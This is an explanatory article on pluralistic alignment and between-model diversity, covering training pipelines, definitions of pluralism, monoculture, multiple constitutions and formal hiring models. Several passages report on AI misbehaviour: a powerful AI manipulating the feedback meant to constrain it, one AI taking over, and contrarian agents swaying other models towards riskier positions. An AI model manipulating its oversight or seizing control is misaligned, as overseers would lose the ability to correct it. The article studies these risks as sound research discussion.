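# Diversity among AI models and pluralistic alignment

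## How AI models come to differ and what pluralistic alignment means

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. People use such models to draft letters, plan trips, sort job applications and ask for advice, including on matters that people disagree about. Alignment is the work of making an AI system act in accordance with human intentions and values. Pluralistic alignment is the part of that work that aims to serve people who hold different values without reducing those values to one average.

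Within-model pluralism means that a single model can present, adopt or reproduce several value perspectives. Between-model diversity means that separate models differ in behaviour, errors or values. If everyone in a country used the same model, and that model accommodated many value perspectives, the country would have a lot of within-model pluralism but no between-model diversity.

### One model from raw data to release

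Differences between models arise in stages during development, and few developers publish enough for outsiders to follow the process. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, published enough for Olmo 3, an English-language model with versions of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage, and the institute released the data and intermediate versions along with the finished model.

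The team first collected 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which held 252.6 billion documents. Filters removed spam, adult content, garbled text and every page that a language classifier did not recognise as English. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion documents. The team then scored these for quality with another classifier, which it had trained using collections of chatbot conversations, among other texts, as examples of good quality. The final mix had 5.93 trillion tokens, or word pieces, of which 76% came from web pages, 14% from academic documents, 7% from program code, and 0.04% from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks. Another developer could keep other languages or define quality differently. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), for example, describes Soofi S, a model whose developers chose a German–English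 corpus.

Developers next choose the architecture, the layout of the network. Olmo 3 is a transformer, the standard design, which uses earlier tokens directly to predict the next one. It is also "dense", meaning every token passes through all the parameters. Soofi S mixes transformer layers with Mamba layers, which carry forward a running summary of the text instead of using every earlier token directly. Developers choose between these designs mostly for cost and speed.

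In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across the whole corpus and adjusts its parameters after each batch to reduce its errors. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, this took about 47 days on up to 1,024 chips, including two shorter stages with extra mathematics, code and long documents. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave as an assistant. Two runs with different random seeds give slightly different models. The Olmo team ran one of the shorter stages twice and averaged the resulting models, because the average scored better on benchmarks. A developer can also start from an existing model's parameters instead of random ones. Solar Open 2 began with parameters transplanted from its predecessor, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

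Everything after this point is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, about 2.25 million of them for the reasoning version of Olmo 3. Other models generated these answers, mainly Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. The team then deleted some, including those with "an excessive number of Chinese characters or Chinese political values". Filtering out political values is a decision about values, and another developer could filter for different politics. They could also use other models to generate the answers or pay people to write them.

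Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers, shifting it towards the better one in each pair. People often judge which answer is better, but Olmo 3's developers used no human judges for its reasoning version. For 200,000 prompts, they treated answers from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B as better and answers from a much smaller Qwen3 model as worse. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for correct mathematics, working code and following instructions. Qwen3 32B scored its responses in open-ended chat.

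Asking people instead does not by itself capture their values, because they can only choose among the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if the model never produces the religious reply, voting cannot reveal that preference. When the researchers drew four answers at a time from existing models, the set included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

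The easiest way to make models behave differently is to give them different system prompts. A system prompt is text that the company deploying a model puts before every conversation. It can set a name, a tone or a list of forbidden topics without changing the model's parameters. Some developers also write a model specification, a public statement of how the model should behave, and train the model to follow it.

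How a model is released determines who can change it afterwards. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes closed models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V4, whose parameters anyone can download, and fully open models such as Olmo 3, which come with data and training code. Open weights let other people produce hundreds of variants, but those people can seldom reconstruct how the original was made. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) reviewed 41 model releases and found that only two adequately documented which languages the training data contained, and only three documented its subject areas. Lu and Van Kleek use the term "model plurality" for deliberately building differences into all these stages.

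### Three forms of pluralism in one model

The usual vocabulary for within-model pluralism comes from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). Below, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $x$ is a question and $y$ is an answer. The examples adapt one about whether a city should expand its car-free streets, from the survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026).

Overton pluralism means showing the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population agree with it. With $W(x)$ for the set of all reasonable answers, the condition is

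$$\mathcal{M}(x) = W(x).$$

Example: the model sets out the case for expanding broadly, for expanding with exemptions and for keeping current access.

Steerable pluralism means adopting a perspective on request. Let $A$ be the set of perspectives that the model should be able to take, and $y_{|x,a}$ an answer to $x$ that faithfully reflects perspective $a$. Then

$$\mathcal{M}(x,a) = y_{|x,a} \quad \text{for every } a \in A.$$

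Example: told to put access for people with limited mobility first, the model answers the street question consistently from that priority.

Distributional pluralism means matching a population's spread of answers. For a population $G$,

$$P_{\mathcal{M}}(y \mid x) = P_G(y \mid x),$$

so the model gives each answer as often as members of $G$ do. Example: if residents split 50%, 30% and 20% over the three street policies, the model's answers over many runs split the same way.

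Each definition requires someone to make a judgement. Someone must decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless choice produces false balance between a sound view and a fringe one. Someone must also decide which perspectives a user may request, and broad labels invite stereotypes. Distributional pluralism needs a reference population, and it repeats a harmful opinion as often as that population holds it. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can also match a population's overall opinions while misrepresenting the groups within it. If 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size favour option A, a model that swaps the two figures still reproduces the overall 50–50 split, but it is off by 60 percentage points on each group. The three aims can also conflict, since a model that gives one-word answers at random, in proportion to a survey, does not show anyone the full range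 of views.

All three definitions describe a property of one model. Sorensen and colleagues state that they formalise how "a single model or system" can be pluralistic, and although they mention monoculture among their reasons for wanting pluralism, their formulas never refer to a second model. Ten copies of an Overton-pluralistic model would therefore all pass the Overton test, while ten models that each argue for a different reasonable view would all fail it, even though a reader who consulted all ten would see the full range of reasonable views.

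The definitions also don't cover how a model is developed. *LLMs' Pluralistic Compatibility* (Engelmann and Movva, 2025) distinguishes behavioural pluralism, which concerns the values a model expresses, from procedural pluralism, which concerns how it is developed. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) includes in procedural pluralism the authority over how to frame a problem, which categories to use and how to appeal. A model could satisfy all three of Sorensen and colleagues' conditions while one company kept all of that authority.

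### Different wording, different errors, different values

"Diversity" among models can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Differences in wording are the easiest to measure but also the easiest to misread, because text can become more alike while the ideas behind it stay varied. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, between 2019 and mid-2026. After AI coding assistants spread, the programs grew more alike in surface details such as variable names. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs that set a random seed (an arbitrary starting number) used 42. But Burtch found no comparable narrowing in how contestants approached the problems. The study covers people's finished work in a setting that rewards originality,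 so it does not show that models themselves offer varied ideas.

Similarity scores also need a baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) gives the example of two metaphors for time, one about a river and one about a thief who steals hours. Pairs like this, which answer the same prompt with different ideas, still score about 0.7 on a common similarity measure where identical texts score 1. A score of 0.7 between two models' answers may therefore reflect little more than the shared prompt.

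Measuring errors requires questions with a right answer. Suppose two models each get 90 out of 100 questions right. Both would fail on about one question if their mistakes were independent, and on ten if they made exactly the same mistakes. The figure of one comes from a simple null model, a statistical baseline for how much agreement to expect from independent models. Real tests need a more careful baseline because some questions are hard for all models.

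A model's values show when no answer is correct and it has to favour something. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) distinguishes agreement in values from agreement in errors and notes that neither implies the other. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) gives an example from one domain, where models reached similar accuracy but differed widely in how well their decision process matched the organisation's.

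A model's explanations can also cover a wider range of values than its recommendations reflect. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a study of clinical decisions, found that models usually discussed values on both sides before recommending something, with an average coverage score of 0.86 out of 1, yet their recommendations were highly consistent. The explanations did well on the study's measure of Overton pluralism, but a patient who followed the advice would have seen little variety. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, did not reliably widen the range of values in the 21 models they tested.

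### Why two names may hide the same sources

AMD's Instella-MoE appears to have little in common with Olmo 3. AMD, a chip company, trained it on its own hardware, starting from random weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only 2.8 billion of the network's 16 billion parameters. Most of its pretraining data came from different collections than Olmo 3's.

For the later stages, by contrast, Liu and colleagues report that they took the mid-training data, the preference pairs and the prompts for reinforcement learning from Olmo 3. In the main phase of supervised fine-tuning, roughly three quarters of the examples came from Olmo 3's set. QwQ-32B, R1 and Qwen3 had written most of the answers in those examples, so both models learned from the same teacher models.

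That overlap can make models alike in all three senses. Both students pick up the teacher's favourite phrases. If a teacher's answer contains a mistake that the filters miss, both students learn it. One team's filter on political content shapes the values of every model that reuses the data. Only a direct comparison could show how alike Instella-MoE and Olmo 3 are, but such overlap makes counting names or companies a poor way to count independent models. Model lineage, the chain of base models, fine-tuned versions and teachers from which a model descends, is a better guide. In the extreme case, two products run on identical parameters and differ only in their system prompts.

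### Monoculture and the kinds of evidence about it

In farming, monoculture means planting a single crop, so that one disease can destroy the whole harvest. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that all decisions of a certain type come from the same algorithm. Its opposite, polyculture, uses different algorithms for different decisions. With language models, the word "monoculture" usually means, more loosely, that many decisions depend on the same model or on models that behave alike. This looser sense matters because systems from different organisations that share a foundation model or training data may end up excluding the same people, an idea that *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) calls the component-sharing hypothesis.

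Hedden and Raghavan warn against trusting the farming analogy. If 90 firms with one vacancy each rank the same 100 applicants, ten people go without a job whether the firms share an algorithm or use 90 different ones. The choice of algorithms affects only which ten. Burtch points to a different danger that is closer to the failed harvest. When many organisations depend on one technical component, its breakdown stops them all.

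Researchers have studied these risks, and the case for pluralism, with six kinds of evidence:

- Philosophical argument can establish what follows from a given view of fairness or legitimacy, for instance whether people whom a shared algorithm rejects have a special complaint.
- A formal model establishes what must happen under stated assumptions, as when Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can suit each firm and still leave society worse off.
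- An audit puts the same questions to many existing models and measures how alike they are at that moment, without showing why.
- Market records, such as download counts and family trees of models, show how many people and products depend on which lineage.
- An experiment that changes one training step and holds the rest fixed can establish a cause, at least for models of the kind and size tested.
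- A simulation, in which models learn from one another over many rounds, shows what could happen under the rules that the researchers chose.

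## Arguments for having many models with different values

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether all good things are good for the same reason. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), monists hold that a single value, such as happiness, explains the worth of everything else. Pluralists hold that several things are good in themselves, such as love, knowledge, piety and justice. Isaiah Berlin added that these goods can conflict in ways that reasoning cannot settle. *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System*, an essay from the R Street Institute, a US policy think tank, gives an example of two professional codes that conflict even though neither is wrong. Medical ethics require a doctor to confess an error, while legal ethics require the doctor's lawyer to advise silence.

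*The Specification Trap* (2025) applies this view to AI. When each of a system's options is best on a different value, the system still has to choose one. It can weight the values, choose arbitrarily, or ask a human every time, though asking becomes impractical at scale. A written constitution does not remove the problem, because the system still has to apply general principles to a particular case. One model acting for everyone would therefore impose one set of weights on everyone.

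Several models would let different weightings of values coexist, but a single steerable model might do the same by using each user's own weighting. The argument for separate models is stronger when a model acts without instructions, or when its developer restricts which weightings a user may request.

### Model plurality at four levels

Lu and Van Kleek (2024), in *Model Plurality*, argue that pluralistic AI should include differences between models as well as a wider range of values within each one. They want to build in these differences at four levels of production: data, architecture, fine-tuning and ecosystem. For each level, they draw on current practice and other research to identify the incentives that keep models alike, the benefits of difference and the measures that could bring it about.

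Developers save money by training models on the same data. English web text is plentiful, and a company that reuses an open collection, as AMD did with Olmo 3's, avoids months of work. But the resulting model can work poorly for people whom the data left out. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, argue that an AI trained on the norms of one social context will seem rude, illogical or even hostile in another. For example, some cultures value bluntness as honesty, while others expect people to speak indirectly and take care to save face. Developers can address this by collecting different data, as Magisterium AI does on a small scale by drawing on papal encyclicals and Catholic doctrine, but a community with little written text cannot fill a pretraining corpus by itself.

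Architecture is harder to vary because existing chips and software suit transformers, which puts any other design at a disadvantage. Public funders could pay for the early versions that no company would sell. The R Street Institute counts differing architectures among the "firebreaks" that could stop one flaw from spreading to every system, but this argument is about errors. Architecture's link to values is much weaker, because a new kind of network trained on Olmo 3's examples and preference pairs would still learn from the same answers.

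Fine-tuning directly changes which answers a model prefers, and it costs far less than pretraining. Product design pushes models towards sameness at this stage because companies want consistent products that work at scale. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that this rewards "a single coherent response distribution", which smooths over disagreement among the people who judge answers. A developer could instead train separate versions on different groups' judgements. An earlier abstract of *Model Plurality* called the fine-tuning level "training method", a broader label that could also cover changes to pretraining.

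The ecosystem level concerns which models people can choose. If people can switch models, no single developer's decisions reach everyone. But having many models does not guarantee a real choice. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and traced which models descended from which. Later generations tended to support only English rather than several languages, but they also tended to have more permissive licences, which make it easier for others to build something different. The R Street Institute favours strong open-source models and opposes rules that impose one moral code or keep new developers out.

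### Can different models lead to new values?

Lu and Van Kleek's most ambitious claim is that plurality allows new values to emerge. The three forms of within-model pluralism all start from existing material: answers that people already find reasonable, a list of perspectives, or a population's current opinions. Lu and Van Kleek want to leave room for values that are not yet on anyone's list. Their argument has roughly this form:

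1. AI models influence the concepts and values that people form.
2. If the models share the same biases and categories, people meet fewer unfamiliar ideas and develop fewer new values.
3. Building differences into all four levels makes models differ in ways that matter.
4. Contact with such models helps people develop values that no single model or developer supplied.
5. It is good for human values to keep evolving.
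6. Developers should therefore build differences into all four levels.

Models plausibly influence their users. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes a feedback loop in which chatbots and users reinforce each other's biases. It is less clear that similar models would stop new values from arising, because people also get ideas from religious movements, novels and arguments with their neighbours. Developers can also change a model at any of the four levels without changing anything its users care about.

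Anyone who argues that different models would lead to new values has to explain how. Leibo and colleagues suggest that in human societies, small groups try out different norms in parallel, failures stay local, and other groups copy what works. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, an essay about how many people should hold power after AI transforms the world, suggests that someone with rare values might act as their "champion", developing the most convincing version and persuading others. But the essay also describes a scenario in which a person tells a very capable AI to make the best case for every known value system and to invent millions of new ones. If that worked, a single model could produce the new values.

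New values can also be bad. Leibo and colleagues point out that societies once considered slavery appropriate. Continued evolution of values is good only if people can compare the results and reject the worst. Having many models with different values gives people more to compare, but it doesn't ensure that they choose well.

### Many constitutions from one lab

Each AI lab now tends to have a single constitution, or model specification. *A Thousand AI Constitutions* argues that each leading lab should instead create many kinds of AI, using many constitutions that reflect different sets of values. It gives four reasons: lower risk, more political legitimacy, "emergent value" and less danger of locking values in.

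The argument from risk resembles diversifying an investment. Suppose each constitution has a 5% chance of containing a serious hidden flaw, and that these flaws are independent. With one constitution, there is a 5% chance that every user gets a flawed model. With ten, the chance that all of them are flawed is

$$0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13},$$

or about one in ten trillion. But the chance that at least one is flawed rises to

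$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

Diversification helps if the main danger is that all the models fail together, but it makes matters worse if one bad model can do irreparable damage. A lab could respond by putting the same safety rules in every constitution and varying only the contested values, but then any flaw in those rules would affect all the models. Even without shared rules, the models' flaws would not be independent if one lab built them all from the same base model with the same training methods.

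One argument for having many models is legitimacy. Leibo and colleagues argue that every decision about a shared AI creates winners and losers, and that society has to keep the losers engaged. Models with different constitutions could mean fewer losers, but the lab would still write all the constitutions. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) similarly argues that even when AI agents run on people's own computers, the vendor keeps the power if it writes the permissions and can revise them.

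Tech Policy Press' *earning a social license for transformative ai* proposes letting outsiders choose the models' values. A representative council of 100 people would adopt several constitutions, and the government would buy only models that follow one of them. Leibo and colleagues note that some people would still be outraged that models with other values exist.

"Emergent value" probably means benefits that arise when different AIs interact, which is a different idea from Lu and Van Kleek's new moral values. In an example from Forethought's essay, each person values a dollar spent on a shared good at 1% of a dollar spent on a personal priority. No one would pay for the shared good on their own. If 100 people each agree to contribute a dollar, each gives up one dollar's worth of value and gets back $100 \times 0.01 = 1$, so they break even. With more than 100 people, everyone gains. AI agents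 with different priorities might make such deals on people's behalf, but they could also fail to agree or fight over resources.

A single constitution could lock in the values of its time long after people would otherwise have revised them. Having many constitutions wouldn't prevent this by itself, since labs could just as easily leave them all unchanged. But it would let people see how other values work in practice, which could help them decide what to revise.

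Competition between labs may not produce enough variety in models' values. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, only Anthropic and OpenAI publish stand-alone documents that specify values for use in training, and separate documents do not guarantee different behaviour. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* describes trying prompts on ChatGPT and Claude for a lecture and finding their responses "more similar than different", except that ChatGPT was willing to roast a short, balding computer science professor. Though informal, this test illustrates why someone who wants variety might ask a lab to create it deliberately.

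Variety across labs has a different advantage because the models have separate owners. If one company goes bankrupt, suffers a security breach or changes its mind about values, its competitors' models stay as they are. A single lab could not provide this protection, however many constitutions it wrote.

A lab can also vary its models' rules by customer without serving people with different values. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* reports that Anthropic's constitution does not apply to military deployments, where the company relied on contracts to set limits.

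### Many overlapping sources of authority

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, start by asking how people who disagree can live together. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would come to agree on one ethics. They see that assumption in "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster". In their view, some disagreements never go away, and societies survive them through conventions, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise.

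One practical argument for having many AIs is that different settings have different norms. A comedy-writing assistant can make jokes that would be unacceptable from a technical support assistant. A single system that does not know which setting it is in has to behave acceptably in the strictest one, so it ends up sounding formal and cautious everywhere. Two specialised apps avoid this problem even if they run on the same language model, because anyone who opens the comedy app has accepted its norms. The argument therefore supports having many products, but not necessarily many base models.

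Leibo and colleagues propose governing these products with an idea from the political economist Elinor Ostrom called polycentric governance, in which many centres of partial authority together cover all the tasks of governing. Users could adjust their own assistants within limits, communities and app developers could set local norms, companies that build base models could set general guidelines, and governments could regulate them all. Each community would "fork" a base model by copying it and training the copy further on the community's own feedback. The base model's provider would remain responsible for fundamental safety, ethical and legal safeguards.

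Most work on pluralistic alignment instead tries to make one AI better at representing many views. Leibo and colleagues think that problem matters much less in a healthy ecosystem, where people can choose an AI that suits them or the task.

However, their own claim that no ethical principles are neutral counts against the plan. If even a minimal set carries assumptions from its writers' culture, as they argue, the base provider's safeguards would carry that company's assumptions into every fork. Regulation could limit this influence, and a community could switch to another base model, but only if a sufficiently different one existed. The forks might also inherit the base model's factual errors.

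A powerful AI might also manipulate the feedback meant to constrain it. Leibo and colleagues reply that society needs decentralised feedback that grows stronger under attack, along with institutions that prevent any person, company or AI from gaining overwhelming power. They leave open how to achieve this against an AI much more capable than the people monitoring it. They also deny that their approach means "anything goes", since communities with different norms can still share procedures for settling disputes and condemn extreme acts such as war crimes.

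### One dominant AI or many

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) compares two possible futures with artificial general intelligence: "AI monotheism", in which one AI controls everything, and "AI polytheism", in which several powerful AIs coexist in a fairly stable balance. A single dominant AI is usually expected to emerge through rapid self-improvement, and its developers would have to align it correctly on the first attempt. With many AIs, people could learn from failures and correct later systems, and coalitions of AIs could resist any one that tried to take over. Millidge considers a world with many AIs more likely because extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns, hardware is hard to scale and the leading competitors are closely matched, but calls the analysis highly speculative.

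Millidge's argument for having many AIs is mainly about dividing power, which is a separate matter from diversity of values. Even five rival AIs could have identical values, and one dominant AI could also accommodate many different values. The argument supports diverse values only if shared values would make the rivals more likely to fail together or collude.

Competition could also destroy what people care about if AIs that spend resources on human welfare gradually lose ground to AIs that do not. The R Street Institute replies that societies already manage rival powers by dividing them, as when courts restrain the police. It proposes separate training environments, oversight bodies and technical systems for AIs with dangerous responsibilities. It argues that even a superintelligence would depend on servers, energy and markets that people could partition. This reply works only while people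 keep control of those things.

Another danger is a rare AI that wants to cause destruction. Forethought's essay has a simple model of the same problem among people who hold power. It assumes that a few people, called "bodhisattvas", will use their resources to pursue the correct values, while a few "rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible. Most people care little about those resources. If $B$ is the number of bodhisattvas and $R$ the number of rivals, the share of the possible value that the world achieves is

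$$\frac{B}{B+R}.$$

Adding powerholders helps at first because it raises the chance of having at least one bodhisattva. But it also raises the chance of including a "destroyer", any one of whom can reduce the total to zero. If destroyers make up between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people, a rate the essay describes as "a wild guess", adding powerholders helps up to about 10,000 and does harm after that. The essay describes such destruction as unlikely, and its main estimate of the best number is between 10,000 and a million.

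These figures do not translate into a number of AI models, because copies of one model can act in millions of places and a developer can test a model before release in ways that nobody can test a person. But they do show that the case for more variety depends heavily on whether one bad actor can ruin the outcome for everyone else.

### Agentic neurodivergence

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão et al., 2026, *PNAS Nexus*) argues that some misalignment is unavoidable. It starts from Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. It argues that a sufficiently general AI will be unpredictable in a similar way, so nobody can guarantee its alignment. The paper therefore proposes "agentic neurodivergence", which means deliberately giving AI agents different objectives so that none can dominate. One agent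 might try to produce the best outcomes, another to follow moral rules, and others to seek truth or novelty.

Turing's result does not establish this much. It rules out a method that works for every possible program, but engineers can still build particular programs whose behaviour they can verify. If the proof does apply to a powerful AI, it should also apply to a group of them, since the group's combined behaviour is also a computation, so the proof gives no reason to trust many AIs over one. A defender could argue more modestly, without the proof, that because alignment methods may fail in practice, it is prudent to have other systems that can counter one that is misaligned.

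The experiment had language models debate ten ethical topics and produced 1,029 comments. One set of debates used models that the paper calls proprietary, with a human expert in AI ethics making provocative arguments. The other used open models, two of which, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, were told to be contrarian. The researchers measured emotional tone, the number of distinct clusters of meaning and sudden shifts in opinion. The proprietary models stayed positive, formed only a few clusters and rarely changed their positions. The open models formed more than 12 clusters and changed position often, mostly under the influence of the two contrarians.

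King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) presents the more varied open group as "a more resilient ecosystem", but the debates do not show this. The two groups faced different provokers, so differences between them may reflect who was arguing rather than openness. The "proprietary" group also included Meta's LLaMA, whose weights people can download. The proposal calls for agents with different objectives, but the contrarians received their roles through prompts.

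The published results show that contrarian agents can change other agents' positions and that some groups of models are easier to sway than others. They do not show that those groups are safer, because they do not test whether diverse agents can stop a harmful one. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues report that the contrarians led other open models to accept or tolerate subversive arguments and to take riskier positions on topics such as euthanasia. A harmful agent could presumably exploit the same openness to influence. King's College London adds that the rigidity of commercial models would make them harder to correct if they were already misaligned, but testing that would require starting with misaligned models and measuring whether others could correct them.

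### Disagreement about pluralism itself

All these proposals are based on the idea that pluralism is valuable. Sorensen and colleagues note that many modern societies value accepting competing perspectives for its own sake. Not everyone does, and a community that believes in one true faith might see a choice of rival constitutions as a way of spreading error.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, argues that promoting pluralism as a universal good contradicts pluralism, and that there is no single correct way to implement it. Supporters of pluralism disagree about what it means. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* connects it to the view that values are relative to cultures, while the R Street Institute follows Berlin in distinguishing it from relativism.

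Kasirzadeh distinguishes between first-order choices, about which values to implement and how to define and measure them, and second-order choices, about who has the authority to make those decisions and by what process. A developer that ignores this distinction can engage in "pluralistic value-washing", using insignificant variety to hide an approach that still rests on one set of values. A lab could release a thousand models that differ in humour and formality but share every important moral judgement. Or the models could differ on serious questions while the lab's executives choose every constitution in private. Kasirzadeh proposes "value cards" that would document both kinds of choice, so that outsiders could tell whether the variety is superficial.

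Someone can accept Kasirzadeh's criticism and still support many models. Leibo and colleagues defend pluralism as a practical way to prevent conflict, which people can accept for different reasons, including self-interest. A religious community might want its own model because it thinks everyone else's is wrong. It would not have to agree that diversity is good, but it would still have to tolerate the other models, so this defence is not neutral. Engelmann and Movva add that designers should explain why pluralism matters for each application. A model that advises families on end-of-life care needs a different justification from one that helps them choose a film.

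## Formal models of shared algorithms and competing providers

Mathematical work on algorithmic monoculture began with hiring. Employers in the same industry largely agree on what makes a good employee but have to guess which applicants qualify, so researchers asked what happens when they all get their guesses from one source. In more recent models, which concern values, several companies offer AI advice, each wants users to do something different, and users can choose among the companies.

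### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hires

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same list, including the same mistakes. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate on its list who is still available. Social welfare is the combined true value of the two people they hire.

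Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. In the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan study, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Let that factor be 2 for the firms' own evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm. An evaluator then ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the expected value of one firm's hire.

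| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

A firm gets a better hire by using the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both use it. Each then expects a hire worth 6.19, but would expect one worth 6.21 if both kept their own evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

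The harm comes from losing a second opinion. If the firms share a list, the firm that hires second has to take the next name on it. A separate list might give a high rank to a strong candidate whom the first list put last. In the example, the best candidate goes unhired 12.4% of the time when the firms share the algorithm, but only 11.6% when they use their less accurate evaluators.

The general theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. This makes it useful to have another independent ranking. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

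These conditions are enough because of what happens as an algorithm gradually improves, starting from the same accuracy as the evaluators. At first, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm prefers its own evaluator, because it values the independence. Once the algorithm is accurate enough, the firm prefers the algorithm. At the point where its preference switches, the firm does equally well either way, but it would do better if both firms used evaluators, because it would then face weaker competition. So at that point, and for a short range above it, both firms would be better off without the algorithm. In the example, both firms choose the algorithm even though it leaves them worse off when its factor is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Above that range, the algorithm is accurate enough that sharing it raises welfare.

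The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are mostly small. In an example with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another example, with a different error model, the loss is about 4%. The loss vanishes under the Plackett–Luce model, another standard model of ranking, because a second opinion has no advantage over the next name on the shared list. With 15 candidates and a particular distribution of errors, the effect reverses, and a firm does better by using the same ranking as its competitor. The theorem therefore shows only that a better shared algorithm can do harm.

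In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove a limit on the harm from monoculture. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg wrote the 2021 paper.) They study Nash equilibria, where no firm can do better by changing only its own choice. For any number of firms and rankings, welfare in equilibrium is at least half of what the best possible choice of rankings would achieve.

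The proof compares the equilibrium with that best arrangement. In the equilibrium, some of the people a firm would hire in the best arrangement have taken jobs at other firms. If these people account for at least half of the best arrangement's value, the equilibrium contains that value too. Otherwise, more than half of the value is in people who are still available. Firms could capture at least that much, on average, by each switching to the ranking they would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, they must already capture at least as much in the equilibrium.

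The bound assumes that no candidate has negative value and, roughly, that each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. A ranking that consistently placed graduates of one college below weaker applicants would break the second assumption. The guarantee weakens as such biases grow, and there is no guarantee if their size is unlimited. Random errors and systematic bias therefore need separate treatment, even when they produce the same error rate.

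### Who gains when employers share an algorithm

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) studies a market with many firms, in which applicants choose among their offers according to their own preferences. A firm's estimate of an applicant is the applicant's true value plus a random error. Under monoculture, all firms make the same error about a given applicant, while under polyculture each firm makes its own. The market reaches a stable matching, meaning that no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to their current matches. In this model, all firms end up requiring the same minimum estimate, and each applicant joins their favourite among the firms whose minimum they meet.

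For example, suppose true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, errors are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, and there are jobs for half the applicants. Under monoculture, the minimum score is 0.5. An applicant whose true value is 0.75 has a 75% chance of reaching it. Anyone who reaches it at one firm reaches it at all of them, so this applicant gets either their favourite job or no job.

Under polyculture with very many firms, nearly every applicant gets an estimate almost 0.5 too high from at least one firm. The minimum score rises to about 1 to keep the number of hires the same. The applicant with a value of 0.75 is now almost certain to get a job, but has only a 25% chance at their favourite firm. An applicant with a value of 0.25 had a 25% chance of a job under monoculture and now has almost none.

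Firms gain from polyculture because together they hire almost exactly the strongest half of the applicants. Peng and Garg prove that this can hold even when each firm's own evaluations are much less accurate than the shared algorithm, provided there are enough firms and very large errors are rare. Applicants who are hired tend to get jobs they like better under monoculture, but a strong applicant who mainly wants to avoid unemployment may prefer polyculture.

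Polyculture also favours people who can afford to apply to many places, since each application is another chance at a lucky estimate. Under monoculture, extra applications do not help. The difference matters in American college admissions, where a single application can cost up to $100.

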